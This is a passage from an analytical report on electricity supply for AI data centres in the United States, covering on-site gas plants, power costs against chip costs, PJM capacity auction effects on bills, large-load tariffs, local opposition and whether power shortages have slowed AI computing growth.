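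xAI saved time both by renting equipment and by starting it without a permit. If it loses, other developers can still do the first but not the second. Federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of air pollution. That is longer than the eight months xAI gained in Memphis, so a developer that waited for its permit could lose the whole gain unless it applied well before it needed the power.

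### Meta's gas plants in Louisiana

Meta chose large combined-cycle plants for Hyperion, its multi-gigawatt data centre in rural north-east Louisiana, and left the local utility, Entergy, to build and own the plants. State regulators approved three plants, with a total capacity of about 2.3 GW, in August 2025. Entergy plans to open two near the data centre in 2028 and the third elsewhere in the state in 2029.

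The gas plants for Meta's Hyperion will be part of the grid, although Hyperion often appears in lists of data centres with their own gas power. If one breaks down, other plants on the grid can replace it, so Meta doesn't need many spare turbines of its own. The plants will also use less fuel per unit of electricity than xAI's. The disadvantage is that the last plant will open more than three years after the regulators' approval. Meta could accept the wait because it planned to expand the site over many years, and because Entergy had secured its turbines before the queue became so long.

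### How much developers have built

The IEA found about 5.6 GW of on-site gas capacity for data centres under construction, nearly all of it in the United States. It counted more than 70 GW "in development" and another 21 GW that companies had proposed. A newsletter, *The IEA Weighs in*, called the 70 GW "proposed" and left out the 21 GW.

The IEA also used satellite images to check 63 planned plants with a total capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, developers had not started work at sites representing 75% of that capacity, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. Completed capacity stayed at about 5%.

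The table includes newer counts from the research firm BloombergNEF, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Cleanview's latest figures are in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

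| Count | Date | Area | Operating (GW) | Under construction (GW) | All plans (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | March 2026 | World | 2 | About 7.5 | 114 |
| Cleanview | June 2026 | US | 2.0 | 1.1 | About 90 |
| Global Energy Monitor | August 2026 | US | – | 16.9 | 189 |
| Cleanview | October 2026 | US | 4.9 | 15.8 | Over 115 |
| BloombergNEF | November 2026 | US | – | – | 165 |

Global Energy Monitor's total is higher partly because it includes plants that serve a data centre from another site. Cleanview's figure for capacity under construction jumped from 1.1 to 15.8 GW, but Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, says that construction "roughly quadrupled" after June, which would give only about 4.4 GW. Cleanview changed its tracking method in October and now records the status of each generator, so some of the increase probably comes from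 reclassifying projects. The growth in operating capacity is more solid evidence, but operating capacity is still only 4.9 GW, about 4% of the total planned.

Most of the rest may never open. About 30% of proposed American gas plants have historically started operating, according to an estimate by Thomas that Human Progress reproduces. Martos found that more than half of the gas capacity planned for data centres had no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter had no start date. Permits and pipelines also cause delays. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's 2.45 GW project, and Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a New Jersey site that is supposed to supply Microsoft.

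The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030, which would serve only 9–20 GW of demand because some of the generators are spares. Cleanview counts plants totalling 20.7 GW already operating or under construction in the United States alone, so worldwide capacity in 2030 could well be near the top of the IEA's range or above it. However, operators will remove some temporary turbines once their sites connect to the grid, as in Memphis.

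If data centres install 30–70% more generating capacity than they need, Cleanview's 20.7 GW could supply about 12–16 GW of data centres. That is a quarter to a third of the growth in peak load that Blanford and colleagues expect from 2024 to 2030 in their medium scenario. On-site gas has therefore become a substantial source of power for AI, but most new data centres will still need the grid.

Most of these plants will also emit more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than a modern utility gas plant, because few will use combined-cycle turbines. Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF told Newsroom America that even plants meant to be temporary risk "fossil fuel lock-in", because owners tend to keep using what they have paid for.

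### What power costs compared with chips

Developers pay for expensive on-site power because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. At $60 per MWh, the 7 TWh a year that a 1 GW data centre uses at 80% of full power costs about $420 million. Epoch AI used a building cost of $30 billion per gigawatt in December 2025, including the chips. If the owner writes this off over five years, it comes to $6 billion a year, 14 times the electricity bill. (Epoch AI itself says that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power.)

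Current sites may cost much more. Jensen Huang told Nvidia's investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. Song and colleagues give construction costs of $10–12 million per megawatt in Virginia, Georgia and Texas, or $10–12 billion per gigawatt, which evidently excludes the chips. Chips and other computing equipment therefore make up most of the total, whether a site costs $30 billion or $55 billion. The next table compares sites at these two prices.

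| Yearly cost for 1 GW | $30 billion site | $55 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| Write-off over five years | $6.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Electricity at $60 per MWh | $0.42 billion | $0.42 billion |
| Electricity at $180 per MWh | $1.26 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Rise in total cost if power triples in price | 13% | 7% |
| A year's delay with the equipment already bought | $6.0 billion | $11.0 billion |

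A five-year write-off overstates the yearly cost of the building, which will outlast several generations of chips. If the owner spread $11 billion of the more expensive site's cost over 15 years instead, the yearly write-off would fall from $11 billion to about $9.5 billion, which hardly changes the comparison.

Tripling the price of power adds $0.84 billion a year. Leaving finished chips unused for a year costs 7 to 13 times as much, assuming they lose value with age even when idle. The tripled price of $180 is realistic, since it is the lower end of the IEA's range for on-site gas with less reliable turbines.

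Lost revenue is another measure of what a delay costs. Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt each year. Thomas cites this deal to support a general estimate of $10–12 billion in revenue per gigawatt each year. At the Nebius rate, the eight months that xAI gained on its first 150 MW in Memphis were worth about $1.2 billion.

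However, revenue overstates the loss if the developer has not yet bought the chips. A developer who knows early that power will be a year late can postpone the purchase, keep the money for that year and perhaps buy better chips. The delay then costs the developer only a year's profit. If each site earned $11.6 billion a year in revenue, the $30 billion site would lose about $5.2 billion, before deducting staff and interest costs. The $55 billion site would lose almost nothing, because its costs would be nearly as high as its revenue. But a site with newer, more expensive chips should also earn more per megawatt.

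The value of getting power a year earlier ranges from very little to more than $11 billion per gigawatt. It is highest for companies that already have chips and customers waiting. Even the middle figure of $5.2 billion would pay for about four years of electricity at triple the usual price.

### The November 2026 study of speed and cost

Newkirk and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley Lab, built this trade-off into a model of the continental United States. They looked for the cheapest way to power an AI training site at each of 4,317 locations, counting the value of opening early. Their main example has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW.

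For each location, the model:

1. calculates the data centre's demand for every hour of a typical year, including cooling for the local climate;
2. designs the cheapest plant that can meet all of this demand in at least 99% of hours, for off-grid gas with diesel backup and for two kinds of off-grid solar with batteries;
3. compares these with buying grid power at local industrial prices;
4. adds the value of the computing lost before each option is ready.

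The two solar designs differ in their wiring. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current and chips use it, but conventional systems convert it to alternating current in between. Keeping direct current throughout saves energy and equipment. It made electricity 18% cheaper on average, and cut the cost in the Permian Basin of West Texas from $330 to $270 per MWh.

The researchers assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas four years including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection between two and a half and five years depending on the state. They valued lost computing at $2.40 per chip-hour, the market price for renting an H100. The formula is:

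speed-adjusted cost = (costs of building and running the supply + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered,

with future amounts discounted by 7% a year.

Grid power generally costs less than on-site generation. But when the value of getting power sooner is included, on-site generation is the better choice in most places, as the table shows. The second scenario assumes that developers can finish a gas plant in three years.

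| Cheapest option after adjusting for speed | Gas takes 4 years | Gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries with direct current | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Grid | 15% | 9% |
| Off-grid gas | Almost none | 35% |

The grid is still a better option than self-generation in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where power is cheap and connections take about three years, and in Maine, which gets little sunshine and has the country's shortest wait for a connection.

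Speed has such a large effect because computing is worth much more than the electricity it uses. In a rough calculation, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1 kW, so an hour of computing worth $2.40 uses electricity that costs 6 cents from a cheap grid or 27 cents from solar in West Texas. Delaying 100,000 chips by a year would lose $2.1 billion of computing. Using solar instead of the cheap grid would add about $185 million a year to the electricity bill, so opening one year earlier would pay for eleven years of the more expensive power.

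This depends on counting the full rental price as lost. That is right for a company whose chips would otherwise sit idle, but it overstates the loss for one that can postpone buying them. In the study, solar beats the grid at the median location only if an hour on a chip is worth at least $1.61. If a third of the $2.40 rental price is profit, a company that can postpone its purchase loses 80 cents an hour, and the grid would be the better choice in most of the country.

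The estimates of waiting times are also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues had no good national data on how long data centres wait for a grid connection, so they used waiting times for power plants, which go through a different process. They assumed that land was easy to get and that suppliers could deliver direct-current equipment at a scale nobody has yet tried. But they also left out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

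The ranking of technologies is less convincing than the finding about speed because the model leaves out most of what developers are installing. It excludes gas engines, fuel cells, rented turbines and any combination of solar and gas. In the main scenario, gas loses because it takes four years, whereas xAI had its first generators running in about four months.

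## Do rising bills and local opposition limit construction?

Data centres that connect to the grid share its costs with other customers. Rising bills have become one of the main complaints against them, along with noise, water use and loss of land. These complaints can delay a project even where power is available.

### How a data centre changes other customers' bills

A data centre can raise its neighbours' bills in several ways. Its demand pushes up the price in capacity auctions, and buyers pay that higher price for old plants as well as new ones. It may need new lines and substations, and utilities usually spread the cost of upgrades to the wider network over all their customers. Higher demand also makes grid operators run less efficient plants for more hours, which raises wholesale prices because the most expensive plant running sets the price for all the others.

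However, a large new customer also helps pay for what the utility has already built. Suppose a utility sells 20 TWh a year and has fixed costs of $1.2 billion, or $60 per MWh. If a data centre buys another 5 TWh, pays the same rate and needs nothing new, the fixed cost falls to $48 per MWh. If the utility has to build lines and plants for the data centre, other customers' bills still fall as long as these cost less than $300 million a year. Above that, their bills rise unless the data centre pays the difference.

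### The market monitor's estimate for PJM

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the July 2026 capacity auction (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost, or 46%, to data centres, according to BTW Media.

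An auction's total cost is the capacity bought times the price. For the July 2026 auction, that was 138,318 MW × $325 per MW-day × 365 days, or $16.4 billion. The monitor reruns each auction with data centres removed from the demand forecast and attributes the fall in total cost to them. The American Public Power Association calls these reruns sensitivity analyses.

| Year covered | Total cost ($bn) | Attributed to data centres ($bn) | Share | Cost without them ($bn) |
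|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 64% | 5.4 |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% | 8.9 |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% | 9.9 |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% | 10.1 |

The middle two rows come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and the first is what remains of the four-auction totals after subtracting the other auctions. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The share attributed to data centres has fallen partly because the price cap limits the actual cost, which narrows the gap between the two runs. The monitor estimated that the cap saved buyers $13.1 billion in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions, Utility Dive reported.

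The estimate is a reasonable measure only of how much less these auctions would have cost if the data centres had not existed and nothing else had changed. The monitor removes every data centre, including those that have handled email and company records for years, so the estimate does not isolate AI's effect. It also doesn't show what share of the bill data centres ought to pay, because removing any large group of customers makes the price collapse when supply is tight. Rerunning the auctions without air conditioning would also produce a huge figure, and the shares of all such groups could add up to far more than 100%. Over several years, the real saving would also have been smaller, because owners would have closed more old plants if prices had stayed low.

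Power Magazine reports that PJM's $16.4 billion figure is not the total cost to customers, because utilities that own plants or have signed long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on that supply.

The research firm SemiAnalysis puts much of the blame for higher bills on PJM itself. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. The paper estimates that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and attributes the roughly 20% rise in the region's bills mainly to the design of the auction. SemiAnalysis sells energy data, and its clients may include companies that would benefit from this conclusion.

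The monitor's own figures support part of the argument. Without data centres, the 2025/26 auction would still have cost $5.4 billion, which implies a price of roughly $100 per megawatt-day, more than three times the previous year's $28.92. Plant closures and stricter accreditation probably explain much of that increase. In slides from July, Monitoring Analytics (2026) said that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs. The two accounts are compatible, because PJM's rules determine how steeply the price climbs as demand grows, and data centres accounted for most of that growth. But their estimates overlap, so adding the $12 billion to the $29.4 billion would count some costs twice.

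The cost to a household is noticeable but not enormous. Data centres raised capacity costs by $10.48 per MWh in the first half of 2026, or 9% of the wholesale price of power, according to the monitor's report (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 a year more if its supplier passed on the whole amount. This excludes data centres' effect on energy prices and transmission costs.

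Fuel contributed at least as much as capacity to the rise in PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025. The total cost rose by $27.15 per MWh. Monitoring Analytics attributes $9.94 of the increase in energy prices to fuel and similar costs, while capacity for all customers added $9.48.

### Why some studies find lower rates

In 2025, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle compared price changes across states from 2019 to 2024. In the states where demand grew most, average electricity prices tended to fall after inflation or rise less than elsewhere. North Dakota, where data centres and the oil industry drove rapid growth in demand, is a clear example. The researchers attribute the pattern largely to fixed costs being spread over more sales, and warn that it may not continue.

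This is consistent with the monitor's estimate, because the study ends before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025 and covers years when many utilities still had spare capacity on their lines. Market structure also matters. Scarcity makes old plants more expensive for customers in PJM, but not where a utility owns its plants and regulators set rates from what those plants cost.

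Average prices can also mislead. Data centres usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so when they buy more, a state's average falls even if no household's rate changes.

In a newer study, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area of California and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth, as reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would raise the bill by 6–10% if suppliers passed it on in full. Across the four grids in the study, data centres paid 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused, or $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion.

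The studies suggest that data centres lowered electricity rates where the grid had spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't. Spare capacity is running out in several regions, so the favourable results from 2019–2024 are a poor guide to the next five years.

### Tariffs for large loads

Many states have approved special tariffs for large loads, with long contracts and minimum payments, so that other customers don't have to pay for equipment that a data centre never fully uses. AEP Ohio's tariff, with its 85% minimum, is one of these.

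In November 2025, Virginia's regulators approved a tariff for Dominion's large customers that takes effect in January 2027. New customers of 25 MW or more must sign up for 14 years. Even if they use less, they pay transmission and distribution charges on at least 85% of their contracted demand, and generation charges on at least 60%. The example below applies those percentages to a data centre that contracts for 500 MW but draws only 200 MW, using hypothetical charges per megawatt.

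| Service | Minimum | MW billed | Monthly charge per MW | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines and substations | 85% | 425 | $5,000 | $2.1 million |
| Power plants | 60% | 300 | $10,000 | $3.0 million |
| Total | – | – | – | $5.1 million |

Without the minimums, the data centre would pay $3.0 million a month, compared with $7.5 million at its full 500 MW. With the minimums, other customers could still have to cover $2.4 million a month if the utility had built everything for 500 MW and found no other buyer for the unused capacity. The tariff reduces their risk by about half in this case.

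A tariff like this covers the utility's own spending, but it can't undo the effect on PJM's auction price. Even when a data centre pays its full share of every power line, its demand makes capacity more expensive for other PJM customers, such as families in New Jersey.

### Making data centres bring new supply

The monitor wants to address the auction price by taking data centres out of the ordinary auctions. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) would make electricity suppliers require any data centre of 5 MW or more that was not running by 1 June 2026 to sign a 15-year contract with a new power plant. The plant would have to be in the same part of the grid and match the data centre's demand hour by hour. Solar farms alone would not qualify, but solar with batteries might. A special auction would match data centres without a contract to new plants,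 and any still without one would lose power first in a shortage.

This would protect other customers better than a tariff, because the data centre and the plant's owner would bear all the risk, but it would be slow, since few new gas plants can open before 2030. The monitor would not count upgrades to existing plants, which rules out deals like Google's 890 MW agreement with Constellation. The monitor's fallback resembles the curtail-first plan that FERC mostly rejected in October, although the monitor argues its version avoids the jurisdictional problem by placing the duty on suppliers.

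The White House and the governors of states in PJM have also asked for the costs of the backstop auction to fall first on utilities with data centres, and then on utilities short of capacity, according to Charles River Associates. But state regulators decide how each utility divides its share among its customers. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM itself told FERC the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers.

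### Ballot measures, moratoria and lawsuits

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Forty went against data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio, where four towns banned data centres above 25 MW and five banned them outright. A 25 MW limit would exclude practically any large AI site. One Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for developments that cost more than $450 million. Several other measures, including some in Illinois, were only advisory.

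Each of these votes covers one community, but states have begun to act too. On 14 July New York became the first to halt large new data centres statewide, for up to a year, according to AP's *New York puts yearlong moratorium on new data centers* (2026). The order covers projects above 50 MW. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports pending requests to connect more than 12 GW of large loads there, not all of them data centres. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

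Texas matters far more for AI. In August its governor ordered a pause in approvals that could delay about 300 large data centres, though many others are not covered, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

Developers will find temporary moratoriums hard to overturn in court. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Permanent bans are easier to overturn in states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, which limit a municipality's power to completely exclude a lawful land use.

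The board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre in September 2025, and the developer sued, alleging exclusionary zoning. The township had little money for a long case and settled within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that construction of the $16 billion project then began despite residents' opposition. But opponents of Virginia's Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres next to a Civil War battlefield, won in court in August 2025, when a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper notice of a hearing.

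### Does opposition stop data centres or move them?

Counts of affected projects vary widely, mainly because some include delays and others only cancellations.

| Count | Period | Includes | Projects | Value ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Cancellations | 25 | – |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | 156 |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | 130 |
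| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | 68 |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Cancellations | – | 260 |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancellations | 16 | 64 |

The counts for the first half of 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) places about $130 billion in cancellations, half of its total, in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that the research firm Relae found $64 billion for the same quarter. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

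Few of these counts are in gigawatts. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW. The $260 billion for 2026 would correspond to 5–9 GW if the announced sums include the chips, at $30–55 billion per gigawatt, or 22–26 GW if they leave them out, at $10–12 billion per gigawatt. The Saline project, at $16 billion for about 1.4 GW (about $11 billion per gigawatt), suggests that many announcements leave out the chips.

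Even the lower range is large compared with the 8–12 GW of peak load that Blanford and colleagues expect data centres to add each year in their medium and high scenarios. But some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, tenants or money, and their developers may have found local opposition a convenient reason to withdraw.

Cancelling a project also doesn't always reduce how much computing capacity gets built. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, noted that several large projects in Data Center Watch's first report had faced no local opposition. Their developers had withdrawn them and submitted similar proposals nearby. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count, local governments rejected seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. None of these decisions prevents a company from building in another county.

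Total spending shows no sign of slowing either. Heatmap reports that the largest technology companies expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, roughly double what five of them spent in 2025. The $260 billion is not directly comparable with this annual figure, because developers would have spent it over several years.

So far, opposition has mostly moved data centres to other sites, which delays them. A developer that loses a site usually also loses its place in the utility's connection queue. Where a new connection takes four or five years, a zoning vote can delay a project longer than a shortage of power plants would. Developers may also end up in places with weaker grids, because the communities near existing lines and substations have often seen the most construction and have the most reason to object.

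Finding another site is also getting harder. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, Fortune (2026) reported, and they are now active in 49 states. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments that adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. A developer can respond to a town's ban by moving to the next town, but a long pause in Texas would be harder to work around, because developers plan about 100 GW of data centres there and few other states could take that much.

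## Has a shortage of power slowed the growth of AI computing?

A data centre needs chips, a finished building and electricity, and the scarcest of the three limits how much computing it can do. Power is the binding constraint if companies could run more computing as soon as they got more electricity, without more chips, money or workers. Nobody can test this directly, but a binding constraint should have visible effects. Companies would have chips in storage, and finished buildings would stand empty until a utility connected them. Installed computing would grow more slowly than before, and developers would pay unusually high prices for sites that already had power.

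### Chips in storage and buildings without power

The best-known evidence of stored chips is a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on the podcast BG2 in autumn 2025. Nadella said that Microsoft was short of power, not chips, and might have chips in its inventory that it couldn't plug in. He said it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for the equipment.

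Nadella was in a position to know, and few chief executives like to admit that they have bought equipment they can't use. But he didn't say how many chips were waiting, or for how long. A company that receives chips every week and opens buildings a few times a year will always have some chips in storage. Construction delays can also make warm shells late, even when the utility is on schedule.

CSIS made the same claim earlier in 2025, when it wrote that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. It called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. As evidence, it cited developers who care more about getting power quickly than about land or the price of electricity, and xAI's decision to rent expensive generators rather than wait. It also cited a lack of spare accredited capacity. In CSIS's view, when a coal plant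 closes, the utility must always replace the plant's accredited capacity before it can serve new customers, so closures and data centres compete for the same new plants.

Developers' behaviour is good evidence that power supply often determines where and when a data centre opens. It is weaker evidence that power limits the total amount of computing, because a developer that rents turbines or moves to Louisiana can still run its chips. CSIS cites SemiAnalysis data showing that over 80 GW of American data-centre capacity could come online by 2030, though it considers power supply the biggest risk to that forecast.

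Few finished buildings are known to be empty. The two in Santa Clara have a combined capacity of only about 100 MW, a tenth that of the largest AI site. But developers rarely finish a building before they have arranged its power, so a shortage would mostly keep them from starting new ones.

Sites with power are expensive. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the usual cost of a data-centre building without chips at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Chase Lochmiller, head of the developer Crusoe, gave a figure of $19.2 billion for his company's sites, including their gas plants. Companies also rent computing from competitors. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic as a user of both of xAI's Colossus data centres. These rentals show that computing that is ready to use is scarce, but customers pay for the chips and power together, so they don't show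 which is in short supply.

### What delayed projects in 2026

Goldman Sachs warned in October 2026 that energy bottlenecks threatened the AI boom, and one of its bankers called power "probably the forever bottleneck". *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bank counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed since January. The bank linked 76 of them directly to local opposition, which leaves only ten for all other causes, including power.

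That count probably understates the effect of power shortages, because a utility that can't serve a data centre usually offers a later date instead of refusing. Still, Goldman doesn't seem to expect the boom to stop. It forecasts that data centres' power demand worldwide will rise by 170% from 2025 to 2030, or 22% a year. The IEA reported that their consumption grew by 17% in 2025.

In the spring, Bloomberg found that companies had started building only a third of the 12 GW of data-centre campuses planned for 2026 (cited in Horton, 2026, *AI is going to run out of power*). A large campus not started by April could hardly open by December, so about 8 GW was bound to be late. However, the cause isn't clear from these figures, and developers announce many projects before they have a tenant or the money. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*,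 blames local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment.

Individual cases give a better idea of the causes:

| Project | What happened | Main reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two data centres in Santa Clara, California | Finished in 2025, but without full power until about 2028 | Local grid upgrades |
| OpenAI's $20 billion project in Georgia | Delayed in August 2026 | A problem with the utility |
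| Oracle's New Mexico site for OpenAI | May open one or two years late | Gas supply for its fuel cells |
| Chevron's gas-powered site for Microsoft in West Texas | Investment decision may slip to 2027 | State freeze on permits |
| Crusoe's 1.8 GW site in Wyoming | Construction paused in June 2026 | The customer asked for it |
| Expansion of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | OpenAI withdrew and Microsoft took over | OpenAI chose other locations |

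The Georgia case comes from Skibell's *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (2026), and the Chevron case from Stan's *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (2026). The Russian technology site ServerNews relayed SemiAnalysis's warning about New Mexico in *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) and Bloomberg's report on Wyoming in *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

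Only the Santa Clara and Georgia delays clearly involve the grid. The New Mexico site was supposed to avoid the grid, but its developers had trouble with a gas pipeline. In Wyoming and Abilene, the customer changed its mind. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also dropping some developments by smaller cloud companies because it considers them risky.

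The Texas delay was political, and it was short for some projects. After a two-month pause, the state resumed approving data-centre permits in mid-November and approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants within a week, according to Thomas of Cleanview. Texas data centres now have permits for about 26 GW of such plants. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised another pause but says she can't stop projects that already have permits. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027 after the November elections.

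### Growth at the largest sites

The largest data centres have grown faster in the past two years than before, which suggests that power is not holding AI back more than it used to.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 9 months |
| Power of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 12 months |
| Computing at the largest AI data centre | Since August 2024 | 7 months |
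| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | Since mid-2024 | 10 months |

The earlier trends come from Epoch AI's study of supercomputers and the newer ones from its data on individual sites. The newer figures for computing and power are consistent with each other. Computing doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, and power doubles every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 40% a year, which matches other estimates of chip efficiency.

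The trend continued through the autumn of 2026. The record in September 2024 was 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts xAI's newer site at 1,475,000 in late November 2026, which is almost 15 times the September 2024 record after less than 27 months.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. On 6 November it ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 was at 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and says that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Another Epoch AI list already puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW.

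The largest site is not representative, though, because its owner can outbid almost anyone for turbines, transformers and land. A shortage would hurt smaller companies first. Chip sales give a broader picture. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with about 93% coming from data centres, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Customers would be unlikely to double their spending if most of last year's chips were still uninstalled. But Nvidia sells worldwide and records revenue when it ships chips, so some American buyers could still be waiting for power.

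Growth in the size of the largest site may slow. Of the sites it tracks, Epoch AI expects the largest in the coming years to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If no other site overtakes Fairwater by then, that size will have taken about 16 months to double from New Carlisle's present size. But Epoch AI includes only projects already under construction, and its *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company could still start a larger one and have it running by then.

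### OpenAI's Stargate sites

Stargate, the $500 billion programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025, is the most closely watched test of whether developers can deliver on time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed the programme's seven American sites in April 2026 and projected that they would exceed 9 GW by 2029. The table combines that review with later reports.

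| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Main power supply | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and grid | About complete in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas engines | First building due in late 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas | Foundations in April; gas supply in doubt |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Mostly new plants and batteries built by the developer | First building due in October 2026 |
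| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | 70% solar, wind and batteries | Foundations in April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid, with batteries | Foundations in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Probably grid | Some land cleared in April |

In August 2025, EPRI reported that OpenAI planned to have 1.2 GW at Abilene by 2026. Only about 0.3 GW was running there in April 2026, half of what Epoch AI had first estimated. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the site's computing equipment at 824 MW by 1 November, or roughly 1.2 GW with cooling and other uses, so the site as a whole met its 2026 target.

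Crusoe finished the first two buildings in 12 months, which Cleanview calls the fastest construction it has measured. The third and fourth were due in March 2026 but were still not online in June. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment also shut the site down for days at a time.

The comparison with New Carlisle weakens the case for on-site power. Amazon began building there at around the same time and relied on the grid. Cleanview estimates that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, about seven months before Abilene reached a similar size. This one case shows that the grid isn't always slower, though not that a utility could connect a new applicant as quickly today.

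It is too early to judge most of Stargate. Epoch AI expects five of the other six sites to be completed in the last quarter of 2028. In Shackelford County, the original air permit covered 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs, and the permit for the full 2,582 MW was issued only on 19 November. In September, two months after SemiAnalysis's warning, an update to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected completion in late 2028. OpenAI has also kept adding to its plans. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the company had leased a further 10 GW campus.

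### Epoch AI's case for months of delay

In December 2025, Epoch AI set out the fullest argument that power would not hold American AI back much. It runs as follows:

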